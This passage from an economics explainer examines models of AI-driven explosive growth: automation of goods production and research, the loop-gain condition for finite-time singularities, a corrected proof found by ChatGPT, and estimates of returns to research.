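The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues Nordhaus's work with monthly updates. The lab kept his tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. It dropped his test of how easily capital substitutes for labour because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also dropped his test of missing productivity growth because there is no regular data for it.

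It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. In the worked example at the start of this section, capital falls from twice annual output to half of it within 70 years. That economy would fail Nordhaus's test in the middle of an explosion unless statisticians counted each better machine as more capital. The data he used do correct for quality, but the correction would have to be nearly complete for the economy to pass.

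The lab added several indicators, including energy use and interest rates. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon. As of July 2026, the lab rated its 12 indicators as follows.

| Evidence for an explosion | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
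| Neutral | Growth of output, of labour productivity and of total factor productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound, because the lab rates an indicator by comparing its recent values with what would have been likely if it had stayed flat since 2010. A share that kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence, and the lab's notes on both indicators describe the continuation of a long upward trend.

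The supply-chain measures come closest to testing the AK model directly. They trace how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital across the whole supply chain. A figure of 100 percent would mean that machines were making the product, and everything needed to make it, without any labour. For electronics the figure is flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century, so these measures show no sign of machines building machines by themselves.

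Productivity is the most disputed of the indicators. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is more optimistic than the lab's neutral ratings. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that AI is entering a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes that there was a technology boom. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent in the four quarters to early 2026, but total factor productivity, the part of growth not explained by added labour and capital, grew by just 0.07 percent after adjusting for how hard firms ran their equipment.

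The CSIS figure is good evidence against a sudden leap in technology, but weaker evidence against an AK-type explosion, which does not require total factor productivity to accelerate. In the worked example, total factor productivity grows by a steady 2 percent a year while output growth climbs from 7 to 38 percent. Labour productivity is the better indicator of an AK-type explosion, but one good year cannot show that its growth will keep rising.

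None of these tests would necessarily give much warning. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines capable of all human work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, whether or not current data suggest that this is close. In a 2001 model by Hanson that they describe, the cost of computing power halves every two years, but for a long time people remain cheaper than machines that could replace them, and the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once the machines become cheaper, growth jumps to 45 percent a year and then stays steady because the supply of land is fixed. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, capital's share of income is constant until the jump, so Nordhaus's test of that share would show nothing unusual before then.

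## Automating the production of ideas

Machines can also take over research while people continue to produce goods. Output can then become infinite in finite time even if no goods production is automated, but only if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. An explosion driven by machines building machines does not require this condition.

### Research by people

When only people do research, the idea production function gives

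growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

where R is the number of researchers and θ is a positive constant. With φ below 1, a constant staff cannot keep growth steady. Suppose φ is 0, λ is 1 and a team adds 2 ideas a year to a stock of 100. That is growth of 2 percent. When the stock reaches 200, the same team still adds 2 ideas a year, which is now only 1 percent. To keep growth at 2 percent, the team has to double every time the stock doubles.

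More generally, if the number of researchers grows at rate n, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1 − φ). Economists call such models semi-endogenous because people inside the model produce the growth, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

If φ is exactly 1, a growing research staff produces a Type I explosion. If φ is above 1, each idea makes the next ones so much easier to find that even a constant staff produces a Type II explosion. Trammell and Korinek infer that φ has been below 1, because steady growth has required more and more researchers.

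### Machines that do the research

The second of the four examples in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues replaces all researchers with capital:

Y = A × L

dA/dt = K × A^φ

In this case, people make all the goods, including the machines, and the machines do all the research. λ is 1, so adding machine researchers does not make each one less productive. This produces a Type II explosion whenever φ is above zero.

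A shortcut makes this plausible. If capital always equalled the stock of ideas, the second equation would become dA/dt = A^(1+φ), a power law with an exponent above 1. But capital takes time to accumulate, so Aghion and colleagues have to show that the delay does not prevent the explosion. They start from the two growth rates:

growth rate of A = (K/A) × A^φ

growth rate of K = s × L × (A/K) − δ

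Ideas (A) must eventually grow faster than capital (K). If they grew at the same rate, the ratio of A to K would be constant, and so would the growth rate of capital, but the growth rate of ideas would keep rising with A^φ. Capital cannot keep growing faster than ideas either, because a falling ratio of A to K slows the growth of capital and speeds up the growth of ideas. Once ideas grow faster, the ratio of A to K rises, so the growth of capital accelerates too.

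It remains to show that they accelerate fast enough. To simplify the algebra, ignore wear and choose units so that s × L equals 1. When the two growth rates are multiplied together, the ratios cancel and leave A^φ. Since the growth rate of ideas is the larger of the two, its square must exceed A^φ. Therefore

growth rate of A > A^(φ/2)

Even a growth rate of exactly A^(φ/2) would take A to infinity at a finite date. Output is A times a constant labour force, so it becomes infinite too.

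Because capital lags behind ideas, the growth rate of ideas ends up proportional to A^(φ/2), rather than to A^φ as in the shortcut. If φ is one half, each doubling of ideas raises the growth rate by 19 percent, compared with 41 percent if capital kept pace.

Whether φ is above zero depends partly on why ideas get harder to find. One explanation, the burden of knowledge, is that researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. Aghion and colleagues think this may not limit an AI that can absorb far more of what is known. Another explanation is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. AI could be better at finding the ideas that remain, but it would not change which ideas are left to find.

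Easy gains in AI research run out, as they do in other fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

### Why machines lower the bar

When machine researchers do get in one another's way, λ is below 1, and the condition for a Type II explosion becomes stricter. Trammell and Korinek derive the general threshold:

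φ > 1 − λ

Suppose the stock of ideas doubles. Each worker then produces twice as much, and once saving has raised the capital stock to match, the economy has twice as many machine researchers. This multiplies the flow of new ideas by 2^λ, on top of the direct effect of existing ideas. With human researchers, doubling the stock of ideas does not add any researchers, so only the direct effect remains. An explosion then requires φ > 1. Machine researchers lower this threshold to 1 − λ.

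When φ + λ is less than 1, growth slows toward zero if the labour force is constant. If the labour force instead grows at rate n, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1 − φ − λ), which is higher than with human researchers. The table shows the results when λ is one half and the labour force grows by 1 percent a year.

| φ | Growth of ideas, people do the research | Growth of ideas, machines do the research |
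|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.17% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1% | Type I |
| 0.75 | 2% | Type II |
| 1 | Type I | Type II |
| Above 1 | Type II | Type II |

Automating research therefore has little long-run effect if ideas quickly become harder to find, but a very large effect if φ is near the threshold.

When φ equals 1 − λ, the feedback exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Growth is then exponential if the labour force is constant. A growing labour force produces a Type I explosion, because each extra worker adds output, some of which becomes machine researchers. Machines that keep getting better at research for reasons outside the model have the same effect. The explosion may be very slow. With the numbers in the table, the growth rate doubles only about every 200 years.

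The threshold of 1 − λ holds if machines do all the research or can easily substitute for researchers. If research tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form and machines do a share β of them, only that part of the research input grows with output, and the threshold rises to 1 − λβ. If λ and β were both 0.5, φ would have to exceed 0.75.

If research tasks are complements and some of them still need people, the threshold returns to 1, however many tasks machines do. Automating a few more tasks then speeds up research for a while but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Steady automation can still sustain growth. In a case Aghion and colleagues consider, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and ideas grow at a constant rate even if the number of researchers never changes, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

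### Intelligence that improves itself

In Good's original story, intelligence improves itself directly, without waiting for the economy to build more machines. To model this, Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones. Let C be productivity at cognitive tasks and P productivity at physical tasks. An AI system works on improving itself:

dC/dt = C^r

If r is above 1, cognitive productivity becomes infinite at a finite date.

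Recent models of AI software explain why r might exceed 1 even if φ does not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes that AI does all the research on AI software and that effective research grows in proportion to software quality. The number of chips does not have to grow. Software then plays the role of capital in Aghion and colleagues' model, and the condition for acceleration is again that φ exceeds 1 − λ. With the 2026 paper's values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

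An explosion in intelligence may not cause an explosion in output. If the economy can do without physical tasks, or can easily substitute cognitive work for them, output becomes infinite when C does. But Aghion and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential. For example, an architect who could design a house in a second would still have to wait for the builders. If ρ is −1 and both kinds of task start out equally productive, even infinite cognitive productivity only doubles output, as unlimited capital did for the single worker in the earlier example.

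The other way to reach infinite output is for superintelligence to improve physical productivity:

dP/dt = C^m × F(K, L)

Here m measures how much intelligence helps physical research, and F is the contribution of capital and labour. P becomes infinite by the date of the intelligence explosion only if m is at least r − 1. Aghion and colleagues conclude that P explodes along with C whenever m is above zero, but if intelligence rises fast enough, the AI spends too little time at each level for physical research to use it much.

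For example, suppose r is 2 and C grows from 1 to infinity over a decade. Suppose also that physical productivity, P, would have risen by 1 unit over that decade if C had stayed at 1. If m is one half, the entire intelligence explosion raises that gain to only 2 units. If m is 1, P becomes infinite, but it has gained only about 14 units when C reaches a million. If m is 2, P keeps pace with C.

Taken literally, the model implies that infinite intelligence would make physical progress infinitely fast as soon as the decade ended, even if m were one half. But most people who use such models expect them to stop matching reality before then, in which case the economy may see a vast gain in intelligence and a modest gain in physical productivity.

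### Research as a search through combinations

The idea production function does not explain how researchers find ideas. In a model by the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, which Trammell and Korinek simplify, every new idea combines old ones. Ten ideas have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Very few combinations are useful, and a researcher can draw on only some of the existing ideas.

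A researcher who can draw on N ideas has 2^N combinations to search. The number of useful combinations the researcher finds depends on an elasticity, η. If η is zero, this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so it is proportional to N. If η is positive, it eventually grows as a power of the number of combinations. The table compares the two cases in arbitrary units.

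| Ideas a researcher can draw on | Combinations | Finds, η = 0 | Finds, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^30 | 69 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10^301 | 693 | 102,300 |
| 10,000 | 10^3010 | 6,931 | 10^32 |

When η is zero, the model reduces to the usual idea production function. If N equals A^φ, with φ between 0 and 1, growth is steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Any positive η produces a Type II explosion, even if a constant number of people do all the research.

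The effect of AI therefore depends on which part of the search it improves. If it makes every researcher twice as productive once, technology moves to a higher path but its long-run growth rate does not change. If it lets researchers draw on more of what is known, φ rises, and so does the growth rate. If it permanently raises η above zero, it causes a Type II explosion. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl argue that AI is good at finding useful combinations among a growing number of possibilities, and point to the search for promising combinations of chemicals in drug development.

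Trammell and Korinek reason that if the model is roughly right, η must be zero today, since growth has not exploded. The table suggests that the absence of an explosion is weaker evidence than they assume. With 100 ideas to draw on, an η of 0.01 hardly changes the number of finds, so a small positive value could have gone unnoticed. But a positive η soon implies absurd amounts of research, since no person or computer could even write down 10^32 useful ideas. The model would have to fail long before the explosion date, though perhaps only after a large acceleration.

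A more recent version of the approach, in Oettl's *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), divides research into four stages: choosing a question, generating an idea, designing a solution and testing it. AI currently helps most with design. In drug discovery, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In software, by contrast, most testing happens on a computer, so AI can repeat all four stages thousands of times without waiting for anything physical.

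Oettl multiplies the productivities of the four stages and concludes that a bottleneck at any one of them constrains the whole. Multiplication is too optimistic to support this conclusion, because it implies that making design ten times as productive makes research ten times as productive, however slow the trials are. The drug example fits better if the stages are complements, in which case a permanently higher η at the design stage would not by itself cause an explosion.

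Individual researchers may also become more productive while collectively exploring a narrower range of topics. Oettl cites an analysis of 41 million scientific papers in which researchers who adopted AI published three times as many papers, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) argues that AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields but also speeds up the replacement of old innovations by new ones, which shortens the monopolies that reward firms for radical combinations.

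### Research spread over more and more products

Semi-endogenous models attribute steady growth to ideas getting harder to find, while a rival group attributes it to the growing variety of products. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* sets out what the rival models imply for AI.

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and every group of ten makes the production of its product 2 percent more efficient each year. If the population doubles, there are 2,000 researchers. But entrepreneurs need monopolies to recover the cost of research, so they develop another 100 products. Each product still has ten researchers, and its production still becomes 2 percent more efficient each year. Doubling the number of researchers has not raised the growth rate, even though ideas have not become harder to find.

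Trammell noticed that nearly all these models have a strange implication. According to them, any country could have reached infinite output in as little time as it liked, long before AI existed, by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. If the 1,000 researchers concentrated on 50 products, efficiency would improve faster, and on 25 products faster still. In the models, large enough quantities of the remaining products make up for the lost variety.

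The exception is the first model of the group, from Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998). In this model, extra researchers working on the same product add very little. The rate of progress depends roughly on the logarithm of the logarithm of their number, so going from a thousand researchers to a million raises it by only about a third.

If returns to research diminish as severely as in Young's model, there may be a maximum rate at which technology can improve. Trammell finds such a maximum plausible, since perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If machines did the research but people still made the goods, growth could rise only to that maximum. If machines made the goods too, the economy would behave like an AK model with steadily improving technology, and the explosion would be Type I.

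Alternatively, the world may have been wasting most of its research on needless product variety. If so, AI researchers that coordinated on a narrow range of products could cause a Type II explosion even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less likely.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates how large the waste would have to be. Under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a one-off hundredfold increase in the size of the economy. It is hard to believe every government and firm has overlooked such a gain, so growing variety is probably not the main reason growth has stayed steady. The paper also calls the severely diminishing returns of Young's escape route "empirically questionable".

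This favours the semi-endogenous explanation, and with it the threshold of 1 − λ, but the evidence does not settle it. Studies of individual products show that improving them takes more and more research, but this could also happen if entrepreneurs replaced each product with a new one once it became too hard to improve. Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher.

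### Why automated research may not transform growth by itself

In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but "may not produce it in isolation", mainly because φ seems too low. A Type II explosion requires 1 − φ to be smaller than λ, but by the estimate they use for the whole economy, it is about three times λ. At that ratio, with the labour force growing by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of a percent to half a percent a year.

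Growth could still be very fast for a time. Suppose that technology is improving by 1 percent a year when automation suddenly multiplies research input by 100, and that the input then stays constant. If λ is 0.5 and 1 − φ is 1.5, technology at first improves by 10 percent a year. It doubles in 12 years, by which point growth has slowed to 3.5 percent. After 60 years, growth is back at 1 percent, and technology is 4.6 times as advanced as at the start, compared with 1.8 times if it had kept improving by 1 percent a year.

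An increase on this scale is conceivable. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips existing in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Information processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American GDP, so it could grow much further before a shortage of people to build it became a constraint.

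The estimate of φ also comes from human research, and machine research might do better. Adding human researchers adds separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can also go into larger systems whose parts work closely together, which would raise λ. The average ability of researchers may fall as more people become researchers, but AI developers could run many copies of their best model. φ might also be higher for AI systems that can consider larger combinations of ideas at once.

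Other constraints could hold growth back even if φ and λ were favourable. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, which could set a maximum rate of progress like the one in Young's model. Better machines might raise that maximum, but nobody knows by how much. Research may also need information that only real economic activity can supply, such as what people learn on the job. Even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

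But research might not remain the only automated sector for long. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines could in principle do all production work, and that faster research would bring such machines sooner. A burst of progress that would otherwise have faded could then make growth permanently faster by leading to the automation of goods production.

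## Automating part of both sectors

Output can become infinite at a finite date even if people still do some of the work in both goods production and research. The two kinds of automation strengthen each other, because machines that make goods also make more machines for research. Aghion and colleagues give this case as their third example, using two equations:

Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

dA/dt = θ × K^β × A^φ

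Capital accumulates through saving. As before, α and β are the shares of tasks automated in goods production and research. The constant θ includes the fixed number of human researchers, and φ is below 1. The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. With the same machines and workers, doubling the stock of ideas doubles output if σ is 1 and raises it by 41 percent if σ is one half.

### Once around the loop

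Suppose ideas grow by 1 percent a year. That alone raises output by σ percent a year. Part of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again, so capital eventually grows by σ/(1 − α) percent a year. The additional machines also do research, so for every 1 percent of growth in capital, the stock of ideas eventually grows by β/(1 − φ) percent. This response is weaker when φ is lower.

Multiplying the two responses gives the loop gain:

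γ = σβ / ((1 − α)(1 − φ))

γ measures how much growth in ideas feeds back into further growth in ideas through capital. If γ is 0.5, growth of 1 percent leads to another 0.5 percent and then 0.25 percent, so the feedback dies out. If γ is 2, it leads to another 2 percent and then 4 percent, so the feedback gets stronger.

In Aghion and colleagues' example, α, β and φ are all one half. This makes γ equal to 2σ, so a Type II explosion requires σ above one half. The table follows three such economies with a constant labour force. Ideas and capital both start growing at 2 percent a year, and machines do not wear out.

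| σ | γ | Output growth, year 0 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | Growth fades toward zero |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | Steady growth |
| 1 | 2 | 3% | 5.1% | 19% | Infinite output in year 238 |

A growing labour force changes the first two outcomes. When γ is below 1, growth no longer fades. The growth rate of ideas settles at 1/(1 − γ) times the rate it would have if people did all the research. A γ of 0.5 doubles that rate, and a γ of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. When γ is 1, a growing labour force produces a Type I explosion. When γ is above 1, the explosion is Type II whether or not the labour force grows.

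Some of the conditions for automating a single sector are special cases of γ > 1. If σ is 1 and people make all the goods while machines do all the research, then α is 0, β equals λ, and the condition becomes φ > 1 − λ. Trammell and Korinek note that learning by doing is the same model after a change of variables. A factory that improves its technology by producing goods is, in effect, using its machines for research.

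### A wrong proof and a right one

The condition itself is easy to guess. If capital always kept pace with output, it would be proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)), and the growth rate of ideas would be proportional to

A^((γ−1)(1−φ))

This rises with a power of A whenever γ is above 1. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek use this shortcut to explain the condition. A proof still has to account for capital lagging behind output.

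Aghion and colleagues made an error in this part of the published chapter. They multiplied the growth rates of ideas and capital together, as they had for fully automated research, and concluded that the growth rate of whichever grows faster rises at least with its own level to the power (γ − 1)/2. This bound is too high. In the economy with γ = 2 in the table, capital grows faster than ideas, so by this bound its growth rate should rise at least with the square root of the capital stock. It actually rises with roughly the sixth root, so capital has to increase 64-fold for its growth rate to double. Output still becomes infinite, but the published argument does not prove it. Philip Trammell spotted the error and wrote a correct proof.

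A version of this proof appears in the 2023 edition of Trammell and Korinek's survey. The proof works by checking whether the growth rates of ideas and capital are rising or falling. If γ is above 1, both rates must eventually be rising, and capital then stays between two powers of A. These bounds are tight enough to show that A reaches infinity at a finite date.

The printed version also has a small flaw, because it treats both growth rates as rising from the start. Suppose that, in the economy with γ = 2, ideas initially grew by 4 percent a year and capital by only 1 percent. Idea growth would slow at first, because capital would grow too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of research. The theorem still holds because both growth rates eventually rise. But a period of slowing technological progress does not show that γ is below 1.

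Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, suspected that a cleaner proof existed and considered the problem an excellent test for AI models. On 13 December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one. Jones published it in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), naming ChatGPT as the author, and commented: "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" The prompt already included the definition of γ and the condition that the singularity occurs when γ exceeds 1, so ChatGPT contributed only the proof.

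### The shorter proof

The proof starts by replacing capital and ideas with two quantities that are easier to follow:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

To see why this helps, suppose that α is one half and the stock of ideas is constant. Without wear, capital grows roughly with the square of time, but its square root grows along a straight line. Raising capital to the power 1 − α removes the diminishing returns from its equation, and raising ideas to the power 1 − φ does the same for theirs. Ignoring wear, the two equations become

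dk/dt = c₁ × a^n, with n = σ/(1 − φ)

da/dt = c₂ × k^m, with m = β/(1 − α)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The growth of k now depends only on a, and the growth of a only on k. The product of the two exponents, m × n, is γ.

The next step is to find out how far capital falls behind. ChatGPT did this by differentiating the second equation again, but dividing one equation by the other is quicker. It gives

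c₁ × a^n da = c₂ × k^m dk

Integrating both sides shows that k^(m+1) eventually becomes proportional to a^(n+1). Using this to replace k in the equation for a gives, once a is large enough,

da/dt ≥ C × a^η, with η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

where C is another positive constant. This inequality already allows for the lag, because it uses the amount of capital that the economy has actually accumulated.

The last step is the integral test that distinguishes the two types of explosion. The time that a needs to climb from a₀ to infinity is at most

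∫ da/(C × a^η), from a₀ to infinity

The integral is finite only if η is above 1, so m(n + 1) must be greater than m + 1. Subtracting m from both sides gives m × n > 1, which is the condition γ > 1. In the economy with γ = 2 in the table, n is 2 and m is 1, so η is 1.5.

By the same calculation, if γ is 1, η is also 1 and a grows exponentially. If γ is below 1, so is η, and a grows only as a power of time.

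The wearing out of machines does not change the condition. Ideas never wear out in this model, so their stock keeps growing as long as the economy has machines to do research. Eventually ideas make the economy so productive that investment far exceeds the loss of old machines.

### How much automation is enough

Economists need values for σ and φ to apply the condition to a real economy. Only the ratio of σ to 1 − φ affects γ, so they can choose the unit in which they measure ideas. If A is total factor productivity, σ is 1 by definition, and φ measures how hard it is to raise productivity further.

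Suppose that σ is 1 and φ is −2, which Trammell and Korinek report as the estimate from the most extensive study of the question, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The condition becomes β > 3(1 − α). If machines do a third of the tasks in goods production, β would have to exceed 2. But β cannot exceed 1 if it is a share of tasks, so even fully automating research would not make output infinite. If machines do 80 percent of the tasks in goods production, β only has to exceed 0.6. The explosion would then still be Type II even if people did a fifth of the work in making goods and almost two fifths of the work in research.

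The analysis so far assumes that adding research input does not make each unit less productive. If it does, an effect called crowding, β is only λ times the share of research tasks that machines do. The ratio of λ to 1 − φ then determines how much automation an explosion requires. Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at about one third. Trammell and Korinek also cite the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who correct for a decline in researchers' average ability and estimate the ratio at about three fifths.

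| Share of goods tasks done by machines | Research share needed, ratio 1/3 | Research share needed, ratio 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1/2 | Impossible | Above 83% |
| 2/3 | Impossible | Above 56% |
| 80% | Above 60% | Above 33% |
| 90% | Above 30% | Above 17% |
| 99% | Above 3% | Above 2% |

The first row is closest to today's economy, where capital receives about a third of income. Automating all research in that economy would raise γ to 0.5 by the first estimate and to 0.9 by the second. Neither value is high enough for an explosion. With the labour force growing by 1 percent a year, technology would eventually improve by about 0.7 percent a year under the first estimate and 6 percent under the second.

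Automating goods production can raise γ much more than automating research can. Each time the share of goods tasks done by people halves, γ doubles, and this can continue without limit. Automating research can raise γ only until machines do all of the research.

Wages would also explode in these partly automated economies. With Cobb-Douglas tasks and competitive markets, workers receive a share 1 − α of income however many machines there are. If machines did 80 percent of the work in making goods, workers would still receive a fifth of income, and their wages would grow without limit as income did.

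### When machines make all the goods

As α approaches 1, the denominator of γ approaches zero, so γ grows without bound as long as β is positive. At full automation, the production function is Y = A^σ × K, and capital grows at the rate sA^σ before depreciation. Capital therefore grows exponentially even if the stock of ideas, A, is constant. If machines contribute anything to research, they also raise A, and the growth rate itself increases.

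The short proof needs only a small change. K^β eventually becomes proportional to a^(n+1), so da/dt does too. Since n + 1 is above 1, the explosion is Type II for any positive β, however hard ideas are to find. This is why Trammell and Korinek find that fully automated production always leads to infinite output in finite time if capital also contributes to research and natural resources do not limit growth.

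A small β can still delay that date by centuries. Suppose that σ is 1, φ is −2 and machines do not wear out, and that capital initially grows by 5 percent a year and ideas by 1 percent. Output becomes infinite after 84 years if β is 1, about 145 years if β is 0.5, and about 510 years if β is 0.1.

### Whether full automation is unnecessary

Aghion and colleagues conclude from their example that a singularity "might not even require full automation". This follows from the equations but depends heavily on the assumption that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form.

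Suppose machines do 80 percent of the tasks in goods production, and the input to each of these tasks rises 100,000-fold. People do the other 20 percent with unchanged input. If the tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, output rises 10,000-fold, and adding more machines would raise it further. If the tasks are complements with ρ at −1, output rises only about fivefold, and adding more machines can never raise it more than fivefold.

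Even slight complementarity therefore rules out infinite output from partial automation of goods production alone, though output may still grow enormously. If ρ is −0.1, the limit in this example is nearly 10 million times the original output, and for a long time the economy would be hard to distinguish from a Cobb-Douglas one. But Trammell and Korinek describe existing estimates of ρ for capital and labour as substantially negative, so Cobb-Douglas is probably too optimistic for today's economy. AI could change this by making machines better substitutes for people.

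How easily tasks substitute for one another also matters in research. If the tasks are complements, human researchers still limit the pace of progress, while if they are easily substituted, partial automation eventually has the same effect as full automation. The Cobb-Douglas case lies exactly between the two and is the only one in which the type of growth depends on the share of the work that machines do.

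The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* defends a weaker claim, that partial automation could make growth very fast for a while. It argues that law and taste may keep people doing some tasks even when machines can do them. For example, state bar associations threatened the start-up DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have an AI model feed live instructions to a lawyer in court. Many expensive buildings still employ doormen, although automatic doors have existed for decades.

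The post uses a later model by Davidson in which larger AI training runs automate more tasks. It adds a permanent ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can do. The table shows the growth of gross world product under different ceilings.

| Maximum share of tasks automated | Peak annual growth | Approximate duration of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | No end |
| 99% | 81% | 63 years |
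| 95% | 71% | 47 years |
| 90% | 60% | 34 years |
| 80% | 44% | 14 years |
| 60% | 23% | 10 years |
| 40% | 12% | 5 years |
| 20% | 6% | None |

With any ceiling on automation below 100 percent, the slowest tasks eventually determine the growth rate, so none of these economies undergoes a Type I or Type II explosion. But growth of 44 percent a year, which doubles output in less than two years, would transform an economy even if it did not last.

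The post also considers tasks that AI can eventually do but that take far more computing power to automate. In the most extreme case, half of all tasks need up to a billion times as much computing power for training as the original model assumes. Full automation then comes 41 years, instead of five, after growth first reaches double digits. In some of these simulations, growth peaks while people are still doing part of the work.

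These simulations show that temporary rapid growth is possible in one model, but not that it is likely. Jones and Tonetti calibrated a different model to the history of automation in the United States and found a "remarkably slow" acceleration, even after machines had taken over most tasks. The tasks in their model are strong complements, so the work that people still do limits output. Jones likewise argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of such bottleneck tasks.

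### Combining the two sectors

The final table combines each degree of automation in goods production with four sources of new ideas. Partial automation means tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form and machines do a constant share of them. In every case, the labour force is constant, φ is below 1, and saving is high enough for capital to keep growing. When machines do all the research, β equals λ.

If an economy exactly meets a threshold, it grows steadily, or undergoes a Type I explosion if its labour force is growing. If it falls short of a threshold, growth fades unless the labour force grows.

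| Automation of goods production | Ideas improve at a steady rate g for outside reasons | People do all the research | Machines do part of the research | Machines do all the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | Steady growth at σg | Growth fades | Type II if σβ > 1 − φ | Type II if σλ > 1 − φ |
| Partial (α between 0 and 1) | Steady growth at σg/(1 − α) | Growth fades | Type II if σβ > (1 − α)(1 − φ) | Type II if σλ > (1 − α)(1 − φ) |
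| Full (α = 1) | Type I if g > 0 | Type I | Type II for any β > 0 | Type II for any λ > 0 |

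## Feedback between software, chips and the wider economy

The loop gain γ represents technology as a single stock of ideas, but AI depends on several technologies that improve at very different speeds. Better software gets more work out of the same chips, better chips provide more computing power per dollar, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Davidson and colleagues combine these effects in a growth model where research in each sector makes research in the others more productive. They estimate that growth could explode if AI did 13 percent of the work in every sector.

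### From one sector to two

The sectors affect one another through AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do. AI labour is the product of software quality, chip quality and spending on chips, so doubling any one of the three doubles it.

Suppose at first that only software improves. AI does a share f of the tasks in software research, people do the rest, and the tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form. When AI labour grows by 1 percent, research input grows by f percent. The effect on software depends on the return to research:

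q = λ / (1 − φ)

The parameter q is the number of times a technology eventually doubles when research input doubles once, and f is the share of research done by AI. If q is 1 and AI does half the research, 1 percent more AI labour makes software only 0.5 percent better, so the feedback dies out. Growth explodes only if f × q is above 1. Since f cannot exceed 1, software alone needs a q above 1, which is equivalent to the earlier condition φ > 1 − λ.

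The feedback is stronger when chips improve too. Suppose q is 1 for software and 5 for chips, and AI does half of software research and 15 percent of chip research. An extra 1 percent of AI labour then leads to 0.5 percent better software and 0.75 percent better chips. Neither loop could sustain itself alone, but together they turn a 1 percent increase in AI labour into a further 1.25 percent increase, so growth explodes.

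### The full condition

The wider economy adds two more loops, because higher output pays for more chips. If AI does a share f of the work in making goods, 1 percent more AI labour raises output by f percent once the capital stock has caught up.

AI can also do research on general technology, meaning everything except software and chips. If workers receive 60 percent of income, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1.7 percent (1/0.6), because the capital stock grows too.

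Adding up the four loops gives the condition for a Type II explosion:

f_software × q_software + f_chips × q_chips + f_goods + f_general × q_general / (labour's share of income) > 1

Davidson and colleagues call the first two terms the technological feedback loop and the last two the economic feedback loop. The final term is the loop gain γ from the model with a single stock of ideas. As in that model, a sum of exactly 1 gives steady growth, or a Type I explosion if the labour force is growing.

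Labour's share of income is easy to observe. The returns to research are much harder to measure.

### The whole economy and chips

The standard estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper calculates research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. It then compares how fast research productivity falls with how fast the technology improves. Assuming λ is 1, the ratio of the two rates is 1 − φ.

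Research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen by roughly 5 percent a year, halving about every 13 years, while technology has improved by 1.5 percent a year. The ratio of these rates puts 1 − φ above 3. The published figure is 3.1, which makes q about 0.32.

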